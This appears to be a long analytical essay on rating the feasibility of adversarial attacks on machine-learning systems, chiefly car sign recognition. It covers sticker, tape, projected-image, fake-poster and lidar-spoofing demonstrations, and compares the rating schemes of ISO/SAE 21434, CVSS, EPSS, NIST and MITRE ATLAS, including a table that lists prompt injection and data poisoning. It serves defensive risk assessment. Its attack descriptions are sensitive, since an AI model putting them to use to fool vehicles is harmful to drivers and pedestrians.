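Attacks on road signs also transfer less reliably. The 2018 poster that hid a stop sign from YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor frames hid it from Faster R-CNN in only 40.2%. Chen and colleagues photographed their three signs from 15 positions and tested the pictures on seven other public detectors. Two of the detectors failed to recognise the sign meant to look like a person in at least 13 of the 15 pictures, but six of the seven recognised the sign with no particular disguise in every picture. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*,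 acknowledge that a good surrogate is not always available or easy to build.

The comparison with cryptography is useful but imperfect. A cipher can survive publication because its security depends on a short key, which its owner can replace. A neural network has no such key, and anyone who obtains its parameters can compute attacks at leisure. The parameters are also inside every car sold, so a maker who loses control of them has to update the whole fleet. Designers therefore have a strong reason not to rely on secrecy. But Kerckhoffs's principle is about what designers should assume, while a feasibility rating is an estimate of how much work an attacker faces. Extracting a model from a car takes time and skill, and the standard gives points for both, as well as for how closely the maker guards its information. A carmaker can fairly claim those points if it knows how well it guards the model.

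### What publication gives the next attacker

The first researchers had to discover that averaging over viewpoints works and how to make a detector's 1,805 boxes miss a sign, but later attackers can look this up. Chen's team published its code, as did Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018). Their method, described in *Rogue Signs*, needs one picture of a sign, where Eykholt's needed many photographs. They also showed that an attacker doesn't have to touch a traffic sign. They altered logos and blank round signs so that a classifier would take them for traffic signs, then drove past at about 10 mph. The classifier, part of a recognition system they had built themselves, gave the label they wanted in 56.6% of the frames where the system detected the logo and 95.2% of those where it detected the blank sign.

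A more finished tool exists for malware. Demetrio and colleagues argue that a practical attack has to suit its application, preserve what the original file does, run automatically and allow fine adjustment. Their free software library does all this for Windows programs, for example by adding bytes in places that Windows ignores, and users can run it by typing commands. To their surprise, some attacks prepared on their own models also got past well-known commercial products. A public library presumably saves attackers part of the tool-building cost that Konstantin Berlin of Sophos described as the main expense.

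All this supports Breier and Hou's point that publication cuts the time and expertise an attack requires, though the attacker still has to find a suitable surrogate. Publication also helps defenders. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the particular model under attack, the defender can run it too and train a better model on the results. This works best for a filter that its owner can update overnight, and it doesn't help against an attacker who recomputes the attack for each new model.

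### What attack researchers ask of their own field

Leading attack researchers see strong reason to keep testing real products, which would be largely unnecessary if a published attack proved feasibility. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking published defences, asks "Do we have real attacks yet?" in a set of slides. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, he judges research by whether it has new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Several of his examples meet the first criterion but not the second, while attacks on ad blockers meet all three.

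Carlini tells his colleagues that they have become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems. He expects this to be harder, and the difficulties to be instructive. Someone attacking a malware detector, for instance, can make almost no queries and doesn't know what model it uses or which file features it examines.

Biggio's closing slides are similarly frank, describing the work of 2004 to 2024 as toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, on which progress has been small. He thinks attacks on language models are more realistic but harder to evaluate, because nobody has clearly defined what security means for these models. He also thinks securing a model in isolation is difficult and researchers need to consider the whole system. Both men want researchers to look for attacks before criminals do, which supports the argument about not waiting for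 victims, but neither treats success against a research model as a finding about a product.

### A high rating for everything

The critics' strongest reply is that rating each attack by the worst published case would not help a company with a limited budget decide which attacks to deal with first. With so many papers in print, there can be few kinds of model without a published attack, so nearly all the feasibility ratings would be high. The company would in effect be ranking attacks by harm alone.

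Gilmer and colleagues write that a useful threat model is non-trivial, meaning that it contains no attack or defence "that is always successful and practical". If a threat model lets the attacker do anything, the attacker always succeeds, and the results don't show which system is safer. They were writing about research, but the same holds for a list of risks.

A list of possible attacks on a road sign might include stickers, a full poster, an altered logo and a bag over the sign. Researchers have demonstrated the first three, and the fourth is obviously possible. If an engineer rates the feasibility of all four as "high", the ratings don't show that a bag takes a minute and works on every car, while stickers need a computed pattern that may work on one model and fail on another.

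Someone who finds the secrecy argument convincing can avoid most of this. Assuming that the attacker knows the model changes only one of the five factors in the attack potential method. The analyst must still score elapsed time, expertise, opportunity and equipment, and the four attacks on the list would differ on several of them. The sticker attacks that Kühr and colleagues graded "low" because they assume white-box access would lose the points for knowledge of the model and might move up a grade. Whether they reached "high" would depend on the remaining work, which an analyst can estimate only by looking at how each experiment was done.

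## The view that ability and observed use should be rated separately

People who hold a third view would replace the single grade with two ratings. For the stickers, the engineer would record ability, meaning how much effort it takes to hide a stop sign from a car this way, and observed use, meaning whether anyone malicious is known to have done it. The ability rating is based on experiments and the observed-use rating on incident reports. A new experiment can therefore raise the ability rating without changing the observed-use rating, and a year without incidents doesn't change the ability rating.

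Both other camps have reasons to accept separate ratings. Critics of published attacks mostly doubt that criminals will bother with them, which is a claim about use, while people who treat a demonstration as proof are making a claim about ability. Observed use also differs from motive, which is a reason to expect an attack rather than evidence that somebody made one.

Security specialists have worked with versions of this split for years, but they draw the line in different places.

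### Motive in the standards that rate effort

The car standard, ISO/SAE 21434, gives no points for motive and deals with observed use through monitoring. Companies that follow it have to keep looking for information about new weaknesses and attacks, and UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to report what their monitoring has found to the approval authority at least once a year. If somebody put computed stickers on real stop signs next month, an engineer would have to look at the rating again. But the rating is based on five scores, for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack takes, so it would rise only if the incident showed that the attack takes less of one of these than the engineer had thought.

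Those factors come from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), under which laboratories test security products such as smart cards. Its definition of attack potential mentions motivation, but its evaluation method gives no points for it either. According to the method, a strong motive could mean that an attack is likely, that the thing under protection is valuable to the attacker, or that the attacker is willing to spend a lot to get it. The method also treats motive as hard to turn into a probability except at the extremes. Leaving motivation out is reasonable for a smart card, because the laboratory has to find out only whether the card withstands a stated amount of effort, not how many people will attack it.

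ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, took the same approach but changed the label. In the 2011 edition of its threat analysis method, the analyst adds up points for the attacker's effort and converts the total into "likely", "possible" or "unlikely". An attack that takes little effort is rated "likely" even if nobody has a reason to carry it out. A manager who reads that word will probably take it as a forecast, and those who want two separate ratings are trying to prevent this confusion.

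NIST made this distinction most fully in its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). For a deliberate attack, the assessor first describes the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, which means how specifically the adversary has singled out this organisation. The assessor then rates, from very low to very high, the likelihood that the adversary will initiate the attack and the likelihood that the attack, once begun, will do harm. A table combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood.

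The guide also has a separate scale for how well attested an attack is. An attack is "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it and "expected" if the organisation's peers or partners have. The next levels are for attacks that a trusted source has reported or predicted, and "possible" is for those that a somewhat credible source has described. The scale was made for threat reports, so it isn't obvious where a research paper belongs on it. The sticker paper comes from a credible source and describes an attack in great detail, but no adversary took part.

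### What the record shows for software flaws

Software security specialists have the most experience rating ability and observed use separately, and they have the data to check how closely the two are related. Software flaws have public identifiers, so specialists can follow each one from its discovery to its first malicious use, if there is one.

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the scoring system for software flaws that the car standard borrows from in one of its example methods. Version 4 of the system (CVSS) came out in 2023. A flaw gets a base score for how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it allows, and the analyst can then adjust the score for exploit maturity, which has three values:

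- "Unreported" applies when the analyst knows of no published exploit code and no attacks.
- "Proof-of-concept" applies when exploit code is public but the analyst knows of no attacks and no tools that make them easy.
- "Attacked" applies when someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or when such tools exist.

The last definition mixes ability with use. A tool that makes exploitation easy counts as much as a real attack, so a public library like the one Demetrio and colleagues wrote for malware could take a flaw to the top value before any criminal had used it. FIRST also treats a flaw as "attacked" when the analyst has no reliable information. That is a cautious choice for software that somebody can patch. But there is seldom any information about attacks on machine learning, so applying the rule to them would bring back the high rating for everything.

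FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model updates the estimate daily from data that include past exploitation and whether exploit code is public. FIRST advises users to set the estimate aside when they have evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA records only observed use. It keeps a list of software flaws for which it has reliable evidence of exploitation, attempted or successful. A researcher's proof of concept doesn't qualify. CISA started the list in November 2021, together with an order that gives federal civilian agencies deadlines for fixing the flaws on it. By the end of 2025 the list held nearly 1,500 flaws, about half of one per cent of the more than 300,000 in the public catalogue, although CISA's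 criteria are strict and leave out flaws that have no clear remedy.

Broader counts give a higher share of exploited flaws. FIRST estimates that 2% to 7% of published flaws have ever been seen exploited. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) covers about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Attackers had exploited about 5.5% of them, and 12.8% had public exploit code. Only about half of the exploited flaws had public code.

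These figures allow a rough test of the two views. If half of the exploited flaws had public code, attackers used about 21% of the flaws with public code and about 3% of those without it. The first rate is about seven times the second, so people who dismiss demonstrations are wrong to expect no connection. But nearly four in five flaws with public code had no recorded attack, and anyone watching only for published exploits would have missed half of the flaws that attackers used. Some of the difference in rates must also come from the flaws themselves, since researchers and criminals are both drawn to widely used software.

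The 5% figure for software flaws does not show what share of published attacks on machine learning will turn up in the wild, for two reasons. A catalogued software flaw is a defect in a product that people use, whereas most of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed tested no real system. Counts of exploited flaws also depend heavily on network sensors that recognise known attacks, and no such sensors detect attacks such as stickers on stop signs.

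### MITRE's three grades

MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, brought a version of this record to machine learning in September 2025. It gave every technique in the catalogue a maturity grade, which it describes as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. Under the definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. It is "realized" if a malicious party has used it in a real incident.

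The word "feasible" can mislead readers who also work with the car standard, because in the catalogue it is the lowest grade and does not describe how easy an attack is.

The catalogue has grown quickly, from 112 entries when MITRE introduced the grades to 178 in the July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). The entries are techniques and narrower sub-techniques, and they divide like this:

| Grade | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries | Share |
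|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 | 10% |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 | 52% |
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 | 38% |

The catalogue classes well over a third of its attacks on AI as "realized", but this isn't the share of all known attacks that malicious parties have used, and it can't be compared with the 5.5% for software flaws. Many entries describe ordinary crime that happens to involve an AI system, such as logging in with stolen passwords or registering accounts under a false name, and these make up a good part of the "realized" group. The "feasible" group is small partly because a catalogue of this kind leaves out most of what researchers publish.

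The grades of individual entries are more useful. These are the ones that bear most directly on laboratory attacks:

| Entry | What the attacker does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| White-Box Optimization | Computes an adversarial example with full access to the target | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization | Computes one by querying the target | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Transfer | Computes one on surrogate models | Demonstrated |
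| Manual Modification | Alters the input by hand, by trial and error | Realized |
| Full AI Model Access | Obtains the model's design and parameters | Demonstrated |
| Physical Environment Access | Changes the scene that a sensor records | Demonstrated |
| Physical Countermeasures | Gets or makes stickers, disguises, decoys or lights | Demonstrated |
| Extract AI Model | Copies a model by recording its answers | Realized |
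| Training Data Poisoning | Tampers with the data a model learns from | Realized |
| Prompt injection, direct | Types instructions into a language model | Realized |
| Prompt injection, indirect | Plants instructions in material the model reads | Demonstrated |
| Infer Training Data Membership | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Feasible |
| Invert AI Model | Reconstructs training data from a model's answers | Feasible |

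All three ways of computing an adversarial example have the middle grade, and so do the entries for physical attacks. Among the ways of altering an input to fool a model, only changes made by hand have the top grade, which agrees with what Apruzzese and colleagues found on phishing pages. The grades also fit the view that ability and observed use should be rated separately. A reader could find support in the table for either of the other positions, since researchers have shown that the computed attacks work on realistic systems and MITRE has not recorded a criminal using one.

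The grades are much less reliable for broader entries. MITRE grades the technique Craft Adversarial Data as "realized". Manual Modification and the three computed attacks are sub-techniques of it. The remaining sub-technique, which uses a hidden trigger in a tampered model, is only "demonstrated". Someone who looked only at the main techniques would conclude that criminals are using adversarial examples, and could not tell that the evidence is for the kind made by hand.

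The entry for physical countermeasures has the opposite problem. It covers patterned stickers, T-shirts, disguises and decoys, and also tools such as laser pointers for disrupting a sensor. The man who got past ID.me's identity checks with wigs seems to have used a disguise, so there is a fair case for raising the entry to "realized". If MITRE did so, the higher rating would also apply to computed stickers, even though the evidence about stickers on stop signs would not have changed.

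In another case, two entries describe nearly the same act. An attacker who queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers may be carrying out Extract AI Model, which is rated "realized", or Train Proxy via Replication, which is rated "demonstrated". The entries differ mainly in purpose. People who extract a model want the copy itself, for instance to avoid paying for the original, while those who train a proxy want a surrogate on which to prepare an attack. An analyst judging whether someone could get a surrogate should probably look at both entries, because a person who can copy a model to save money can also copy it to prepare an attack. Separate entries make sense for observed use, where purpose matters, but are misleading about ability.

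Some grades are out of date or wrong. MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes as "feasible", although it cites large frauds in its own description of the technique, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It gives the same grade to using an off-the-shelf model as a surrogate, but Wang and colleagues used off-the-shelf detectors to prepare stickers that worked on a production car. That looks like a demonstration on a realistic system under any reading of the definition. An engineer who relied on the grade would rank the sticker attack's first step a level too low.

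Even a perfectly maintained grade would leave out most of what an engineer needs to know about ability. "Demonstrated" covers both a red team exercise on a company's own copy of a product and an attack on the product in public use. The grade doesn't measure effort or distinguish an attack that works every time from one that, like the stickers, fails on most cars. Because there is only one scale, a technique loses its earlier grade when it reaches "realized", so a reader can't tell whether anyone tested it under controlled conditions. The three grades rank evidence of use, with research at the bottom, and a full version of the separate view would need an effort rating next to them.

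MITRE encourages readers to use the grades to set priorities. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a filter that lets users sort emerging threats from mature ones. The filter is useful for a bank with a small security team but riskier for a carmaker, because setting it to "realized" hides every computed and physical attack on the list. The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for helping with the latest phase of work include banks, security firms, Microsoft and Verizon's business arm, but no carmaker. With these contributors, MITRE will presumably learn of attacks on company chatbots sooner than attacks on road signs.

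### Putting the two values back together

Someone still has to decide what the two ratings together mean for the product. The car standard's example table has room for only one feasibility grade, so an engineer who has written "medium feasibility, no known malicious use" must choose whether the lack of known use should lower the grade. An engineer who lowers it has largely adopted the critics' view, while one who doesn't is basing the decision on ability alone.

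Existing schemes show how much the overall rating depends on the rule for combining the two ratings. Suppose an assessor using NIST's guide thinks the sticker attack would have a high chance of doing harm once somebody tried it. The overall likelihood is moderate if the assessor rates an attempt as unlikely, and low if the assessor rates it as highly unlikely. Experiments cannot settle which rating is right, and with no recorded incidents there is little other evidence. Separating the ratings makes the judgement about motive visible, but the overall rating still depends on it.

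In FIRST's scoring system, public exploit code can raise a flaw's score more than an observed attack does. Take a flaw that lets anyone on the internet seize full control of a system without a password or any help from its user, with no effect on other systems. It scores 8.1 out of 10 when there is no public exploit code and no attack, 8.9 when there is public code, and 9.3 when attackers are using it. The public code adds 0.8 points and the observed attack only another 0.4, although most people would call the attack stronger evidence. CISA instead made observed use decisive, so a listed flaw gets a deadline whatever its score.

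EPSS takes its weights from data. Its designers didn't have to decide how much a published exploit should count, because they could see from thousands of exploited flaws how often one precedes an attack. This is the best way anyone has to set the weights, but it isn't available for attacks on machine learning. A model like EPSS needs many recorded attacks as well as many cases without one, and there are no recorded attacks using computed stickers. Even if there were, a 30-day forecast is of limited use to a company whose cars will be on the road for fifteen years.

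The two values also affect each other, so any simple rule for combining them is suspect. An attack that becomes easier attracts more people, and the software figures suggest that published attacks are used more. An assessor who gives the stickers a high chance of success because the method is public, and then a higher chance of an attempt for the same reason, has counted publication twice. An assessor can also make the opposite error by relying on a lack of recorded attacks after a new tool has made the attack easy, since many attackers may have ignored it only because it was hard.

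Separate ratings have a practical advantage because they go out of date at different speeds. Experiments on a given car model stay informative until its maker changes the software or somebody publishes a better method. The record of use can change in a week, and Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates its catalogue monthly. An engineer who has kept the ratings separate can revise one without reassessing the other, and a reviewer can see which one changed.

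The weight should also depend on how quickly the owner can respond to such a change. A carmaker may need months to design a fix, test it and get it into every car, so a lack of observed use should lower the grade much less for the stop sign than for spam.

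## Whether attacks that fool a model also fool a production car

An engineer needs tests on cars that people can buy to rate how hard it is to fool a car's sign recognition. Researchers have published several since 2019. In each of the early tests, they attacked one or two products and usually succeeded, while Wang and colleagues mostly failed against four recent car models. This is partly because the software around the recognition model makes some attacks on signs harder than research papers suggest and others easier.

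### The first tests on cars and driver aids

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried to make a production car misread speed limits. They worked for Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, but they had no inside knowledge of the car's sign reader and could see only which sign it reported. So they trained their own classifiers on photographs of German speed signs and used them to compute altered signs, starting from the method of Sitawarin and colleagues. Like Athalye, they averaged over random viewing angles, sizes and brightness levels, drawing new ones at each step of the calculation. They also kept the changes to shades of grey, which a driver might take for wear or sun damage.

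They first guessed that fewer than 5% of such signs would work on the car, so they might have had to print hundreds. Instead they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photographs through a classifier not used to design the signs. They kept about 100 candidates that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views. They picked a smaller set of these by eye, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

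That 40% is the success rate of signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so it overstates how often the method works. But an attacker needs only one good sign, and each candidate took one to four minutes to compute. Computing all 1,500 one after another would take 25 to 100 hours, which would add few points for elapsed time. The 40% also depends on what counted as a success. Morgulis and colleagues counted a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute, and a failure when the car did not react to a sign at all. Someone trying to hide a speed limit would count no reaction as a success.

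Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on Tesla's driver assistance system, which uses cameras to find lane markings and steers between them. The lab put stickers on the road, and Autopilot mistook them for lane markings and steered the car into the oncoming lane. Later that year, Morgulis and colleagues thought that nobody had yet shown such an attack in real driving conditions.

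The stickers were cheap, but preparing the attack took a lot of skill. According to lecture slides from KAIST, a South Korean university, the attackers reverse-engineered the car's firmware and then searched for the markings that best created a fake lane. The feasibility rating would be low for the first attacker, but someone who could copy the finished markings would need much less effort.

The security company McAfee showed how large that drop in effort can be. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes its 18-month project on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). The researchers first computed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread signs. They then put stickers on signs in front of 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X cars, which used a camera system from the supplier Mobileye, and almost at once the cars read a 35 mph sign as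 85 mph.

The researchers then tested how few stickers the attack needed, and got from four down to one strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3. In one of the cars, the driver could tap a lever twice to set the cruise control to the limit it read on the sign. When they did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and they braked well before it reached that speed.

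Anyone who read the post could repeat this attack with a roll of tape, so the demonstration proved that the attack was highly feasible against those cars. But the final version used no gradient, so it also fits the critics' view that simple tricks are the ones to worry about. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time", and Fortune (2020) reported that the company did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists.

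Some attacks don't need to alter a sign. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, hid a stop sign in nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement, half a second in all. When they played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a road on their university campus, a Tesla Model X driving towards it on Autopilot stopped. The car's depth sensors could have revealed that no solid sign was there, but its software relied on the camera. The television stood in for an internet-connected billboard, and an attacker would also have to get the altered advertisement onto a real one.

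Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reported that the same group had earlier used a projector. A projected picture of a person on the road made the Tesla brake suddenly, and projected lane markings made it veer towards oncoming traffic. The researchers only had to make the image bright and sharp enough and correct its shape for the camera's angle. A drone and a portable projector cost a few hundred dollars.

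They also fooled a Mobileye 630 PRO, and *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) reports that a traffic sign projected from a drone did too. In these tests the device gave a false notification. The vision system failed in much the same way as Tesla's, but the harm would be much smaller because the 630 PRO is an add-on that warns the driver and does not steer or brake (*MobilBye*, 2019).

### What the makers changed

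| Demonstration | Maker's response | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Altered speed signs (Morgulis and colleagues) | None reported, and the team did not name the car | None |
| Stickers on the road (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | Tesla called it "not a real-world concern", since the driver can take over | None to lane recognition; updates in 2017 and 2018 fixed a separate flaw that let the lab steer the car with a gamepad |
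| Tape on a speed sign (McAfee) | Neither Tesla nor Mobileye planned to fix the existing system | Mobileye said that newer versions handled such cases; a 2020 car with its latest camera resisted the attack in very limited tests |
| Projected images (Threatpost) | Mobileye saw "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw"; Tesla declined to comment | Tesla removed experimental stop-sign code that the researchers had switched on; no change reported for projected people and lanes |

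Mobileye also argued that a human could have misread the taped sign, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. This and Tesla's remark about drivers taking over are reasonable points about harm, because an attentive driver may prevent an accident, though a driverless car lacks that protection. Neither point affects whether the attack is feasible, since the tape is just as easy to apply whether or not anyone is watching the road.

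The only improvement to a vision system in the table came with a new camera. The older cars remained vulnerable, and McAfee noted that they still made up a sizeable share of Tesla's fleet. An engineer can learn a lot about a 2016 Tesla from the taped sign, but very little about a car with a different camera.

### Thirty attempts on four newer cars

Each of these tests involved too few products to show how common the weakness is. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether published attacks on signs work on commercial cars in general. They chose three sign-hiding methods that had already transferred from one research model to another in the physical world: the 2018 stickers by Eykholt's team, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues that had also worked on one unnamed production car.

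None of the inventors had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as reported, or better, against the original research models, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the results that followed.

They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO version 5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed limit sign. The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They had agreed with the makers not to say which four. One car recognised only stop signs, one recognised both kinds and two recognised only speed limits. Six attack designs for each of these five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations.

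Each run started about 50 metres from the sign. The cars recognised every unaltered sign in every run. An attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the car did not display the limit as it passed the sign, and an attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign before passing it.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
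| Stickers by Eykholt's team | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The vulnerable car was the one that recognised both kinds of sign, and each successful attack worked with only one of its two surrogates. The success rates reported in the original papers didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate failed in every test, and the one with the lowest succeeded once. So an engineer can't rule out an attack just because it transfers poorly between research models. The vulnerable car did worse than typical research models against the stickers by Eykholt's team. Wang and colleagues didn't know why, but suggested, for example, that the maker might have been trying to avoid false alarms or that the car's recognition model might be old.

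Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that works only 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in 20, so "always worked" is a stronger description than the data support. Three failures are also weak evidence that a single combination can't work. The 84 failures across the other 28 combinations are much better evidence that few of them had a good chance of working on these cars. Testing one car took more than two hours, and the researchers feared that the light would change during a longer session, which can affect whether an attack works.

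They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it includes all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. They told all four makers about the results but report no change to any car.

### A car that remembers the sign

An attack succeeds at the model level if it fools the recognition model by itself, and at the system level if it makes the whole product fail. Success rates at the two levels can differ widely if the software around the model remembers what the model has seen. To test for this memory, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot.

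Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, typically drops a lost object within three seconds. These cars instead stored the sign's type and position until they had passed it. This makes sense because a driver who loses sight of a stop sign behind a lorry still has to stop.

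Hiding a sign is much harder when the car remembers signs it has detected, because one clear look during the approach defeats the attack. The same memory makes planting a fake sign easier, because the car needs to be fooled only once. Researchers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works, and that average can be badly misleading. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half. Its average is 50%, but against a car with this memory it would never hide a sign and would always plant a fake one.

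Wang and colleagues turned this into formulas. In simplified form, let the car have m chances to register a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the probabilities that the attack works at each of them. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The number of chances is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is how long it must see the sign to remember it.

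In a simplified example with invented numbers, a car has 10 chances to register a sign, and an attack works at each one independently with probability 0.9. To hide a real sign, the attack must work all ten times, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To plant a fake sign, it has to work only once, which is almost certain (1 − 0.1¹⁰). A much weaker attack, with a probability of only 0.2 at each chance, would almost never hide a sign but would still plant a fake one 89% of the time.

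The researchers then reprinted the attacks, filmed them outdoors and ran the detectors on the video. They calculated the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign, and a second score that accounts for the memory.

| Hiding attack | Full access: frames | Full access: with memory | Transfer: frames | Transfer: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers by Eykholt's team | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
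| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The transfer figures are averages over six other research models. With the memory included, they fall to around 13%, much closer to the 6.67% on the real cars than to the 51.6% in the original papers. Attacks with full access to the model also score low, so an attacker who stole the car's model might still fail. A single stretch of road where an attack doesn't work is enough to ruin it. The stickers by Eykholt's team worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

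The memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. When the attacker had full access, the method of Zhao and colleagues was about three times as good at hiding signs as at planting them, measured by frames. With the memory included, it scored 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for planting.

The memory can't be the only reason the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without it also recognised stop signs, and none of the six designs fooled it. Two designs did fool a car that had the memory. Whether the attack transfers to the car's own model must matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues say only that the memory may be a major factor.

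The formulas also treat the car's chances to recognise the sign as independent. They probably aren't, since a sticker that fools the model at 20 metres is likely to fool it at 19. If success at one distance makes success at others more likely, the car's memory hinders the attacker less than the calculation suggests. The results on the cars fit this better than they fit independence, since each design worked in all three runs or in none. The calculation also needs a value for t. The researchers never held up a sign for less than one second, but they averaged over values of t from a twentieth of a second to one second, and the smaller values make hiding look harder.

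The test took place in a sunny car park at 5 mph, and the low speed may have made hiding attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but less than four at 30 mph. By Wang and colleagues' formula, each car therefore had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as it would have had at 30 mph. The stickers could work better at normal speed than the 2 in 30 suggests, unless motion makes them less effective.

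### Fake signs on production cars

Tests on production cars should show whether the memory helps fake signs, but Wang and colleagues had tested only hiding attacks on their four cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fake signs. They used a text-to-image (T2I) generator to design posters that look to people like graffiti or a logo but that a detector identifies as a road sign. An attacker could put such a design on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

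The researchers drove two production cars past the printed posters ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs, although the researchers had no access to either car's model. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought one of the attack images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

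The memory accounts for only part of the contrast with 2 in 30, because the method had also improved. In a simulation with eight research detectors, the new images worked 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for an earlier fake sign by Zhao and colleagues.

A separate test in a driving simulator showed that one detection is not always enough. The new image made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, and the older fake signs never did. The detector picked up the older signs only at short range, which left the car too little time to react. So a car may display a fake sign without acting on it. On the two production cars, the researchers checked only the display.

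An engineer could reasonably give the two kinds of attack different ability ratings. For hiding a stop sign, the evidence supports a low or medium rating on an untested car and a higher one on the car that two designs fooled. For planting a fake sign, it supports a higher rating on any car that reads signs with a camera, since a poster worked almost every time on two cars whose models the attackers had never seen. Putting up a genuine 5 km/h sign could have a similar effect and takes no computing, but other drivers and the police are less likely to recognise the poster as a sign.

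### Whole driving systems and laser sensors

Between a self-driving car's recognition model and its brakes, other software tracks objects over time, compares data from the sensors, predicts where other vehicles will go and plans a path. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that made a model miss its target more than 70% of the time did not affect the full driving system.

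The extra software doesn't always help the defender. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, robots and drones, and traced how an error would have to spread before a vehicle did something dangerous. In one of their cases, an attacker fires a laser at a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and makes it detect a car that isn't there. Current attack equipment has trouble placing this fake car within 5 metres of a modern sensor, where it would force the victim to brake hard. A fake car farther away is easier to create. If it seems to be moving, the prediction software may extend its path until it crosses the victim's, and the victim brakes anyway.

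Until recently, laser attacks had been tested only at speeds up to 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that finds the sensor with an infrared camera, aims at it with a precise motor and fires an array of lasers. They pointed it from the roadside at a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, starting when it was 110 metres away. Real objects disappeared from the sensor's view at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which the team gives as the braking distance at that speed.

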